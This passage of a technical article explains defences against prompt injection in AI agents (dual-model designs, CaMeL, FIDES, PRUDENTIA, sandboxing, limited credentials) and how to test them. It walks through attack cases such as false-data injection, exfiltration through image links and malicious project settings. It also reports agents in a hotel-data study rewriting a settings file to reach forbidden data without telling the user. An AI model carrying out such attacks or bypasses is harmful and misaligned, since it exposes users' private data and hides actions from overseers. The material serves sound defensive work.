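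The user chooses logged-out mode before the agent reads any page, and the browser enforces that choice by leaving out the cookies. In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended this mode for any task that doesn't require the user's accounts. He considered logged-in mode most appropriate for well-defined actions on very trusted sites.

A trusted site can still display text from people the user has no reason to trust, such as product reviews on a shop's pages. The protection is also weaker if the agent asks to log in halfway through a task. By then it may have read an injection, and the user has to decide whether the task needs the account or an attacker prompted the request. Logging out also doesn't remove anything the user typed into the request. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas's agent could draw on earlier chats, although they tested it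 in the logged-in setting.

### When the session has too little data

Many of the tasks people most want to hand over to an agent require an account. A logged-out agent can compare flights but can't change a booking. Someone who keeps having to log the agent in will probably start leaving it logged in.

It is also hard to predict which data a task will need. AirGapAgent's minimiser sometimes left out necessary fields even though it had a clear task and a tidy profile. Parker concedes that it is hard to get the balance right before seeing how users' tasks interact with the limits, and Google plans to adjust Chrome's gating to reduce unnecessary friction. Users complain immediately when a limit is too tight, but nobody notices when a loose one exposes data the task doesn't need, so developers will be under more pressure to loosen limits than to tighten them.

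Suppose the support desk receives 1,000 tickets a day, and 4% of them need a second record, for instance because the customer has two accounts or sent a gift to someone else. With access to one record per ticket, the agent would fail on 40 tickets a day. The company could let the agent request the second record, but a hijacked session could make the same request for any customer. A member of staff could handle those 40 tickets instead. That person should check the original ticket and the customer's account before granting access, because the agent's explanation of why it needs the record may have come from the attacker.

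Some jobs need data about every customer. To find duplicate accounts, for example, an agent has to compare all 40,000. The company can still leave out the fields that the comparison doesn't use, such as payment details and order histories. It can also run the job in a session that has no access to tickets and no tool for sending replies.

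## Keeping untrusted text and private data in separate model contexts

Some tasks need both untrusted text and private data, however narrow the agent's credential is. An assistant that answers mail, for example, has to read what strangers write and look things up in its user's files. The developer can still divide the work between two context windows, so that one model reads the stranger's email without access to tools and a second model calls the tools without seeing the email.

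### One model plans and another reads

Willison proposed this division in April 2023 in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, because an injection might take it over at any moment. A controller, written as ordinary code, runs the tools and stores the results in variables. The privileged model receives the variables' names but never their contents.

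Suppose the employee in the earlier example asks for a summary of the latest email, which happens to be the stranger's:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and call it `email_1`.
3. The controller fetches and stores the email, and reports only that `email_1` is ready.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `email_1`.
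5. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `summary_1`.
6. The privileged model asks the controller to display `summary_1`, and the controller puts the summary on the employee's screen.

The email contains an instruction to send the personnel letter to an outside address. The quarantined model may try to comply, but it can't send anything, and the letter isn't in its context. The privileged model could fetch and send the letter, but it never reads the instruction. The stranger can still change the summary, and Willison warns that an injected message could persuade users to copy their own data into an attacker's website.

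The protection fails if the quarantined model's free text reaches the privileged model. A summary of an injection can contain the injection, so a controller that returned the summary to the privileged model would pass on the injected instruction. Willison makes an exception only for answers that code can check, such as one category from a fixed list. He called his own solution "pretty bad" and worried that developers would accidentally break the rule as they added features.

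The planner also can't do tasks that require it to read untrusted text, such as carrying out a request in a colleague's email. It can still reply to urgent messages if the quarantined model labels each one "urgent" or "not urgent".

### A correct plan with the wrong address

Two years later, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a flaw in the design. Willison (2025) explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's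 address instead. The agent would then follow the original plan but send the document to the attacker.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a formal model of an agent that replies to an email. The injection can't add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model copy private notes into the reply, which the plan then sends. So if the model that reads untrusted text can also see private data, the system has to check where that model's answer goes.

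### How CaMeL checks where each value came from

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL to close this gap. It keeps the two models but has the planner write the whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of Python, before any tool runs. For the request about Bob, the program might look like this:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
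address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one line at a time. When it gets to `ask_reader`, it calls the quarantined model. The plan can require the answer to be a validly formatted email address. This rules out a paragraph of instructions, but the model could still return the wrong address.

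The interpreter also labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, the labels record a value's sources and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data rather than grant access to it. In the example, `address` inherits the label of `notes` because the quarantined model extracted the address from the notes.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. A policy for `send_email` might allow only recipients the user already trusts. The attacker's address isn't trusted, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user. It would also ask about Bob's real address if that address appeared only in the notes.

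*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injection can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL's policies, by contrast, take into account which data the message contains and where the recipient's address came from.

Data can also leak through the path a program takes. If the plan sends a routine message only when a private file mentions a merger, anyone who receives the message can infer from its arrival that the file mentions one. CaMeL's strict mode addresses this by giving anything that depends on a condition the labels of the data in that condition. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a related leak in the version that labels only the values. If an attacker can see the arguments of refused calls, those arguments may reveal the private notes, so the log of refusals needs as much protection as the notes. Showing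 only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

The division also improves privacy, because the company that runs the planning model receives the user's request but none of the tool results. The quarantined model's task is easier, so it could be a smaller model on the user's own computer.

CaMeL's main drawback is that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users still have to approve some actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the use of Python, because features such as exceptions and code that inspects itself make it hard to prove in advance where data can go. It recommends a language designed for security.

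### How FIDES combines labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses information-flow control, which means labelling data by source and sensitivity and blocking actions that would move it where its label forbids. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL's planner writes the full plan at the start, while FIDES's planner chooses one step at a time.

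FIDES gives each value two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the value. When the agent derives a new value from several others, the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result.

For example, suppose the company treats mail from its own personnel department as trusted, and the agent drafts a message using both the personnel letter and the stranger's email:

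| Value | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel letter | Trusted | Employee, personnel department |
| Stranger's email | Untrusted | Employee, stranger |
| Draft based on both | Untrusted | Employee |

Only people on both lists may read the draft: {employee, personnel} ∩ {employee, stranger} = {employee}. FIDES would block sending it to the stranger or to the personnel department, which has no permission to read the stranger's email.

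Two policies use these labels. The integrity policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the agent chose it based on trusted data. The confidentiality policy allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents. It limits what a hijacked session can send and to whom, but it doesn't prevent the hijacking. A developer can let a message go out if it meets either policy. The employee can then send the personnel letter to an accountant, because the decision came from the employee's own request.

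FIDES hides a tool result in a variable only if the result would make the planner's context less trusted. When the planner fetches an email, it might receive the sender's address and a variable name in place of the body. It can open the variable, but from then on its context counts as untrusted and the integrity policy blocks consequential actions.

To avoid this, the planner can ask a separate model a question with a limited set of answers. Suppose the user wants the agent to add a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The separate model reads the emails and answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the details into a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. A policy can let the planner read the yes-or-no answer because one word is unlikely to contain an injection. But whoever wrote the email can still influence the answer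 and put a false meeting in the calendar.

### What the two designs achieve on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injections, while FIDES carried out none with its policies on and 21 with them off. Without the policies, nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and acting on what it read.

The table shows the percentage of user tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

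| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged with equal weight for each setting, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the undefended agent completed 84%. Many of the failures were by design, because users in the banking tasks often ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, for example to schedule a transaction, and the integrity policy is meant to block that. In other cases, GPT-4o confused the variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's score in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may complete more tasks. The absence of successful attacks depends less on the model, because the policy check runs outside it.

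That result depends on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked as untrusted every field in which AgentDojo plants an injection, but a company labelling its own data won't know where attacks will appear. They also excluded a few cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks, such as messages that the policies allowed and injections that changed only the text of an answer.

CaMeL's creators wrote that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later reported that, with GPT-5.2, CaMeL in strict mode completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for an undefended agent.

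Both systems also make extra calls to the model that reads untrusted text, which adds delay and uses more tokens. Costa and colleagues didn't try to make FIDES efficient, but they suggest it could ask several questions at once or run several tools in parallel.

### Planning around the policies

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to comparing these systems with an undefended agent that acts freely. Many real agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, so the researchers also count how often each system needs approval. Their system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and gives the planner the labels and policies so it can look for a plan that complies. The planner must explain why it needs to open a variable before opening it.

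PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a document, which relabels it as trusted. For example, if an email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions after the agent reads it as untrusted text.

On AgentDojo with o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES across completed tasks (19.2 against 36.8), but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

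The researchers also used WASP, a benchmark with simulated Reddit and GitLab websites. Injections diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and took about as many steps as the ordinary agent. WASP suits this design unusually well because the user only asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, which it can do without reading what other people wrote.

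Endorsement may be the riskiest part of PRUDENTIA. If the user endorses an email that contains an injection, the policies treat the injection as trusted for the rest of the task. The tests assumed a person would stop any action that came from an injection, but most of the paid testers described earlier approved a clearly dangerous command.

Labels can also follow data into an agent's memory. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including an attacker's bank account, and whose user asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday. The paper's system saves each result with its labels and shows later planners only a description of the result. It also plans the whole task before running any tool, in a restricted language of the kind that critics of CaMeL's Python had recommended. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version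 with several requests in a row. But checking the labels reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the system completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks act on data from outside.

### Separating applications and narrowing the agent

A developer can also put each application in its own context. In *IsolateGPT* (2024), every application, such as email or a cloud drive, runs in a separate process with its own model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request and selects the applications needed for it. If the user wants to email a file from the drive, the hub starts the email application, and ordinary code passes messages between the drive and email applications in a fixed format. An injection in the file therefore can't directly access the emails that the email application has loaded.

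IsolateGPT doesn't separate data within an application. A mailbox can contain both a stranger's email and a personnel letter, so an injection in the email could still reach the letter. As with Chrome's origin limits, data can also move between applications used for the same task.

Some developers build a more limited agent instead of a general-purpose one. A 2025 paper quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* recommends this, arguing that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they rely on current language models. The paper's six patterns restrict an agent in different ways.

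| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request the developer did not prepare for |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Changing course after reading |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, and another step combines the answers | Details that don't fit the limited answer, and links between documents |
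| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only as variables | Decisions that depend on what the text says |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Changes to the plan, and the time spent writing policies |
| Context minimisation | Code removes text from the context window once the agent has used it | Details that a later step might have needed |

A support desk could use an action selector for common requests. The model would read the ticket and choose an action, such as sending return instructions. An injection could make it choose the wrong action but couldn't make it write a reply containing someone's address. Staff would have to handle unusual complaints.

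### Agents that can call one another

If the model that reads untrusted text can ask another agent for help, it can indirectly use that agent's tools. The security company AppOmni found this problem in Now Assist, a feature of ServiceNow's business software that lets agents discover and call one another. An attacker's text could cause an agent with few permissions to call a more powerful one, which the attacker could then use to copy company data, alter records or gain further privileges.

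The attack, which AppOmni calls second-order prompt injection, worked even with ServiceNow's protection features on. By default, ServiceNow grouped agents into teams whose members could find each other. Aaron Costello of AppOmni told The Hacker News (2025) that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings. AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for these agents, recommends supervising their actions, disabling the setting that lets them act without supervision, and separating agents with different duties.

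An inventory of what a session can reach has to include the other agents it can call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how an injection planted in a database can cross from one CaMeL agent to another, even though each agent separates planning from reading. CaMeL treats the request it receives as trusted, so if that request contains text another agent took from the database, the planner processes the injection as though the user had written it.

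### False facts without an instruction

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. Choi and colleagues named this agent data injection in July 2026. A tool result contains facts that the tool supplies, such as an email's sender, and text that anyone can write, such as the email's body. Punctuation separates the two. An attacker who puts similar punctuation in the body can make the model process part of it as a second email from a colleague. This often works even if the punctuation is wrong, whereas a conventional program would treat the whole passage as one body.

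The agent then continues with the user's task, but with false information. The researchers demonstrated this on real products:

| Products | Entry point | False information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | Product review | A button's identifier | The agent tries to load more reviews and clicks "Buy Now" |
| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Comment on a GitHub issue | The comment's author | The agent runs the attacker's command on the developer's computer |
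| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Description of a proposed code change | The result of a check that never ran | The agent accepts malicious code without reading it |

Approval requests didn't solve the problem. Claude in Chrome asked for approval before clicking but didn't say which button it would click. The coding agents used the false information to explain their actions, so a user would probably have believed them. The click attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

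The researchers then added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and tested GPT-5.2 with several defences. Only 0.2% of 935 usual AgentDojo injections succeeded even without a defence, whereas data injection succeeded almost half the time.

| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Classifier scans incoming text | 50.0% | – |
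| AlignmentCheck | A model compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% | – |
| IsolateGPT | Planning is separate from running applications | 40.7% | – |
| Random field names | The attacker can't predict a field's name | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL without policies | Dual-model design | 25.0% | – |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Labels and policies | 23.1% | – |
| Progent | Rules restrict tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
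| CaMeL, strict mode | Labels also follow conditions | 0% | 36.5% |

The classifier flagged none of the data injections because they contained nothing that looked like an instruction. AlignmentCheck looks for actions that depart from the user's request, but the actions in these attacks still matched the request. AlignmentCheck referred 14 attacks to a person, but its stated reason was correct for only one of them.

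The dual-model design stopped about half of the attacks that would have worked on the undefended agent. In the rest, the quarantined model extracted a false value and the plan used it. CaMeL's labels should have caught these, but Choi and colleagues found a bug in normal mode that dropped the labels from extracted values. Normal mode therefore stopped only two more attacks than CaMeL did without any policies.

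Strict mode's low completion rate may be partly due to how the test defined an attack. The test counted an attack as successful if it put false information in the agent's final answer, so the researchers extended CaMeL's policies to cover answers as well as tool calls. A company that cares only about data theft could use looser policies, and its agent might complete more tasks. The test also used only one model, and the researchers wrote the attacks themselves, so the 49.1% isn't an estimate for other agents.

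Random field names and Progent each reduced task completion by only a few percentage points. Random names did little to stop attacks that added an item to a list. For example, when the user asked for the total of all transactions, the agent often included the attacker's fake transaction. Progent's rules worked only when they covered the argument that the attacker had changed.

### What the guarantees cover

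When the labels and policies are correct, a system like CaMeL or FIDES can guarantee that untrusted text doesn't determine the agent's consequential actions, and that private data doesn't pass directly to anyone who isn't authorized to read it. These guarantees hold however persuasive the injection is.

The guarantees also depend on the user, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy. They wouldn't have stopped the attack in Anthropic's phishing exercise, because the user pasted in the malicious prompt. A malicious tool description could also mislead a planner that reads it. Girrens and Wang offer an optional mode that hides the descriptions from the planner, but the planner then often fails to match its plan to the available tools.

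FIDES blocks direct transfers of private data, but an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer some information, and the timing and size of network messages can also reveal some. Costa and colleagues accepted these leaks because preventing inference from the order of calls would forbid too many useful actions. After reading anything private, an agent could do almost nothing that an outsider might notice.

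An attacker can also put false content into an action that the policies allow. If a user asks the agent to summarise three emails for a manager, one of the emails can make the summary empty or misleading, and the agent will send it to the right person. A stricter policy could require trusted content in every message, but then the agent couldn't send a summary of any outside email.

The policies in FIDES's AgentDojo test didn't check tool arguments, so an attacker could still have supplied a false value for a call the user wanted. In the invoice example, the user wants to pay the supplier, and only the account number is false. A policy can stop that payment if it requires the account number to come from the company's supplier records, but someone has to keep those records correct and write the policy before the invoice arrives.

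## Comparing isolation levels on one case and testing them

In the support-desk case, the attacker opens a ticket and receives the reply. The table shows what a hijacked session could disclose under six designs. The first is the original agent, the next four each add one control to it, and the last combines three controls.

| Design | Records readable | Notes readable | Exit left | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
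| Original agent | 40,000 | 200 | Ticket reply | The attacker can get any customer's data |
| Fresh session per ticket, no shared notes | 40,000 | 0 | Ticket reply | The attacker can get any customer's record |
| Sandbox | 40,000 | 200 | Ticket reply | The attacker can get any customer's data, but the company's machine is safer |
| Credential for the ticket's author | 1, the attacker's own | 200 | Ticket reply | The attacker can get other customers' details from the notes |
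| Reading model that returns fixed fields | Any one per ticket, chosen by the attacker | A few per ticket | Ticket reply | The attacker can get one chosen customer's record at a time |
| Limited credential, no shared notes and reading model | 1, the attacker's own | 0 | Ticket reply | The attacker can get a wrong answer to their own ticket |

A fresh session removes the notes only if the company also disconnects the shared memory. The sandbox doesn't change the counts because the records arrive through the look-up tool and leave in an ordinary reply, neither of which passes through the sandbox.

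The limited credential restricts a hijacked session to one record only if no other tool reveals information about other customers. For example, a search tool that reports how many customers match a name and a street would let an attacker confirm where someone lives without opening a record. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), which proposes filtering records before they reach the agent, measures one case of information leaking through counts but doesn't claim to prevent it.

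### The false customer number

In the fifth design, a reading model turns the ticket into a customer number and a problem category. A second model, which never sees the ticket, looks up the customer and writes the reply. An injection in the ticket can make the reading model return another customer's number. If the category is "confirm delivery address", the reply then gives the attacker that customer's address. The attack works without compromising the second model, because the number is in the right format and the second model's credential covers every customer.

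Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested a similar weakness with tools for hotel data. The user was authorized to see data for three hotels but was working on only one. The tool accepted a hotel number and checked that the user was authorized to see that hotel's data. In 41 trials, the user's message gave a plausible business reason for comparing hotels. The agent requested another hotel's data in 26 of them, and the tool supplied it every time. The other 15 trials used three versions of GPT-5.6, which never made the request.

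The researchers then removed the hotel number from the tool, so the server took the hotel from the session's settings. In 56 trials, no agent obtained another hotel's data by calling the tool as intended. In 12 of them, however, the agent used a command line to change the settings file or write a new one, then called the tool again. None of these agents told the user what it had done. The test software stored the settings as plain text, whereas the researchers' production system uses a signed token. That system rejected a token they had altered without re-signing.

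A rule in the prompt against retrieving other hotels' data also prevented every leak in 33 trials. The true leak rate could still be as high as 10% with so few trials, and the rule might work less well on another model. For the support desk, the safer choice is a look-up tool that doesn't let the agent enter a customer number and instead takes it from the ticket author's login, stored where the agent can't edit it.

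### When an innocent customer forwards the attack

Suppose a customer receives an email that claims to come from the company and contains an injection. She logs in, pastes the email into a ticket and asks whether it is genuine. The limited credential now gives access to her record, which is the one the attacker wants, and the reply goes to her.

The attacker therefore needs another way to get the data out, such as an image in the reply whose web address contains her home address and phone number. Code that strips images and outside links from replies would block this. The reading model would help too, because the attacker's web address would never reach the model that writes the reply.

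The reading model can still return a false category. If one category is "genuine company email" and another is "suspected scam", the injection can make it choose the first, and the company will then tell the customer that the scam email is genuine. No private data leaves the support desk, but the customer may give her own data to the attacker. Code could instead check whether the email is in the company's record of sent mail.

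A reviewer should therefore fill in the table once for each kind of person who might deliver the injection. A limited credential protects other customers in both cases, but it protects the ticket's author only if the attacker has no other way to get the data out.

### Multiplying probability by reach

A reviewer can combine the chance of a successful attack with the number of records it exposes:

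expected records = probability of success × records taken

If an attack has a 9.5% chance of succeeding over 100 tickets, as estimated earlier, and a success takes all 40,000 records, the expected loss is about 3,800 records. The company would actually lose either no records, with a 90.5% chance, or all 40,000, with a 9.5% chance. A plan for notifying 3,800 customers would be far too small if an attack succeeded.

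The average also depends heavily on how much data the attacker takes in each successful attack and how often they try. The table uses the earlier assumption that each ticket independently has a 0.1% chance of success.

| Tickets the attacker opens | Chance of at least one success | Expected records if one success takes all | Expected records if each success takes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 3,800 | 0.1 |
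| 1,000 | 63.2% | 25,300 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39,700 | 5 |

The last two columns differ by a factor of thousands, but the number of records is a poor measure of harm. Leaking the address of one customer who is hiding from a violent former partner could do more harm than leaking thousands of order histories.

Published average success rates can hide the same difference. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI systems, reports an average success rate of 57% for five attacker goals against a Claude model from 2024. One goal was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The theft succeeded much less often than the average, so using 57% as the probability of losing all the user's files would overstate the expected loss. But CAISI warns against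 dismissing the theft, because the damage would be much greater. A reviewer should estimate the probability separately for each goal.

The company can limit how many tickets one account may open, but an attacker can create more accounts. It has firmer control over how many records a hijacked session can expose. With the limited credential and no shared notes, a hijacked session exposes no other customer's record, however many tickets the attacker opens.

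### Planting marked secrets

The counts in the first table assume that each control works as intended. To check this, a tester can make a copy of the support desk with invented customers and plant a unique string behind each control as a fake secret. If one of these strings turns up in the wrong place, the tester knows which control failed.

| Where the tester plants the secret | Control | The control has failed if |
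|---|---|---|
| Another customer's record | Limited credential | Any tool returns the secret |
| A note about another customer | Separate memory | The session can find the note |
| A file and an environment variable outside the sandbox | Sandbox | A command can read either one |
| The text of the ticket | Reading model | The secret appears in the second model's context window |
| The ticket author's own record | Checks on outgoing messages | The secret reaches anyone except that customer |

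The tester should decide in advance exactly what counts as a leak. *The Framing Gap* counted a trial as a leak if the agent's reply contained the secret or if the agent tried to send it to any server except the trusted one. The sending tool never opened a connection, so nothing could escape. This is a safe start, but a simulated tool can't reveal a gap in a real proxy. A second round therefore needs the real tools, with a mailbox and a web server owned by the tester to receive what the agent sends.

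Test injections need careful handling because they can work on other agents. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff shared the successful prompt in its internal Slack, where some of the company's agents could read it. Anthropic added a marker string to the discussion so that staff would notice if an agent read it.

### Replacing the model with a script

A test with the real model may not reveal a missing control, because the model may refuse the attack anyway. *Parallax* (2026), which presents a system for checking agents' actions, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every attack whether the checks were on or off. It therefore replaced the model with a script that sent harmful tool calls directly to the checks, a method it calls "Assume-Compromise Evaluation".

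The first runs showed that the rules didn't cover credential files or some system files. After the researchers fixed these gaps, the default settings blocked 277 of 280 harmful calls and none of the 50 legitimate ones. The strictest settings blocked all 280 harmful calls, but also 18 legitimate ones. The 277 blocked calls are a poor guide to how the system would handle new attacks, because the researchers had adjusted the rules after seeing the results of their own tests. The method is still useful for finding gaps in the rules.

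For the support desk, the script would hold the same credential and tools as the model and make the worst calls they permit:

- look up the neighbouring customer numbers, if the tool accepts a number
- search for customers and notes with an empty query
- save an instruction in a note, then open a session for another customer and look for it
- put a planted secret in the reply as plain text, in encoded form and in an image's web address

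In the design with a reading model, the script should take that model's place and return every permitted combination of fields, including other customers' numbers. This test would find the false-number weakness immediately. A tester who instead tried to trick the real reading model might fail and wrongly conclude that the design was safe.

The script also needs some calls that should succeed. If every look-up returns nothing, the credential may be limiting access as intended, or the database may be offline. Baig and colleagues guarded against this ambiguity by checking that one user's credential returned no rows outside that user's hotels, and that an unrelated user's credential did return the unrelated user's own rows.

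Tool calls that are harmless individually can combine into a harmful sequence, which a list of single calls may miss. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that writes a separate policy for each task. To test these policies, the researchers assume that an attacker controls the agent and ask whether any series of permitted calls would achieve the attacker's goal. They first check whether the policy forbids a tool the attack needs. Next, they replay a known attack where one exists, then give another model the policy and the goal and have it look for a permitted way to achieve that goal. People judge the remaining cases.

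They compared these policies with a simpler control that only listed the tools each task could use:

| Benchmark | Attack cases | Blocked by the tool list | Blocked by Sapien's policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

For Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, the researchers wrote attacks that used the tools and data each task already needed. The support desk is open to the same kind of attack, because it needs its reply tool and an attacker can use that tool to send data out. The percentages are shares of test cases, so they don't estimate how often a real attack would succeed. When a company tests its own agent, any sequence that gets through is a fault to fix.

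A script can't measure how often the real model would follow an injection, so testers still need to attack the model itself and adapt to its failures. In its 2025 tests, CAISI developed new attacks on one set of office tasks and tried them on others. The success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81% for the best new one. Making 25 attempts at each of the five goals described earlier raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

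A later public competition produced more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against every model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. A company considering a cheaper model can therefore start by testing it with attacks that succeeded against its current one.

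### Checking the exits and repeating the tests

The tester should look for the planted secrets in the places an attack would send them, because the agent's report may omit what it did, as happened in the hotel tests. For the support desk, the tester should read the test web server's logs and open each reply in the mail programs that customers use.

Some effects remain after the session ends. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) graded the damage from 150 hijacking tests on each of four open-source data-analysis agents. Successful attacks on the agents that connected to the database most often affected later steps of the same session. Attacks on three of the four agents also reached the host computer, where some created scheduled jobs that kept running the attacker's commands. The fourth agent's sandbox prevented this. The tester should therefore check for new scheduled jobs, changed files and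 saved memories, then start a fresh session and run the script again. OWASP AI Exchange's public guide *AI security testing* lists poisoned memory, escape from the agent's environment and attacks that spread between agents among the threats that ordinary single-request tests don't cover.

The company should repeat the tests whenever it adds a tool or connector. If it adds the courier web tool considered earlier, the script must also try to write the planted secrets into web addresses. The company should also retest after updates, because a connector on another company's server can change at any time after a customer approves it. Anthropic advises running any remote connector from outside its reviewed directory on fake data first.

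Some checks can run at every start. *Parallax* describes software that has the agent's process try four things a working sandbox should block: writing a file on the host, reading one, connecting to a forbidden address and getting into the process that enforces the rules. If any attempt succeeds, the software refuses to start. These probes would catch a disabled or misconfigured sandbox, but not a credential that gives access to too many records.

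### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

A script that replaces the model also misses anything that happens before the model runs, such as the start-up flaws in Claude Code mentioned earlier. Researchers at the security company Check Point reported three of these flaws between July and October 2025. Teams use a project's settings file to share one configuration, so anyone who can add to the project can change what Claude Code loads on a colleague's computer.

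Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe what a malicious file could do:

| Reported | Effect of the settings | When it took effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ran any command on the developer's computer | As soon as the developer agreed to trust the folder, without a further warning | August 2025 |
| September 2025 | Started a malicious connector | Before the developer could read the trust question | September 2025 |
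| October 2025 | Sent Claude Code's traffic, including the developer's access key, to the attacker | Before the developer answered | December 2025 |

Anthropic published its notice of the last flaw in January 2026. Its account of these reports describes a command that ran before the trust question, but in Check Point's test of the first flaw, the command ran just after the researchers accepted. They had expected a second request for permission because the question said Claude Code might run files "with your permission".

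The stolen key could expose more than one developer's data because keys in the same Anthropic workspace share its stored files. The service blocked users from downloading files they had uploaded, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by asking Claude to make a copy, which they could download. An inventory of one developer's laptop would have left out the rest of the team's files.

Anthropic fixed the first flaw with a clearer warning, and the other two by blocking connectors and network requests until the developer answers. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) reports that a later version of Claude Code replaced the question with a more general one that doesn't mention connectors. If the developer accepts, a project can still start its own connector with the developer's full access and no sandbox. Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI also start a project's connectors once the user trusts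 the folder, although Gemini's question lists the connectors by name.

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, reasoning that a user who trusts a folder consents to all of its settings. This is reasonable for a developer who has read the settings, but the trust question doesn't prompt anyone to read them. The argument doesn't apply to automated build servers, where Claude Code runs on proposed code changes and nobody is there to answer the question. Adversa AI, a security vendor, planted a fake key on such a server. Seconds after the job started, the key arrived at the researchers' collection address along with all the server's other environment variables.

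A tester can check for this with a project whose settings try to run a harmless command and contact a test server. The tester opens the project, leaves the trust question unanswered and records every new process and connection, then accepts and records again. The tester should also run the same project through the build server to see whether outsiders' code can run there alongside real keys. Adversa AI recommends keeping production secrets off any build server that runs Claude Code on proposed changes.

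### What logs and monitoring miss

In a real attack, the stolen record contains no planted secret. If an injection makes the support agent look up the wrong customer, the database logs a valid request from a known credential. Anthropic says that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log "just shows a successful, authorized API call". Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this adds delay and won't catch every injection.

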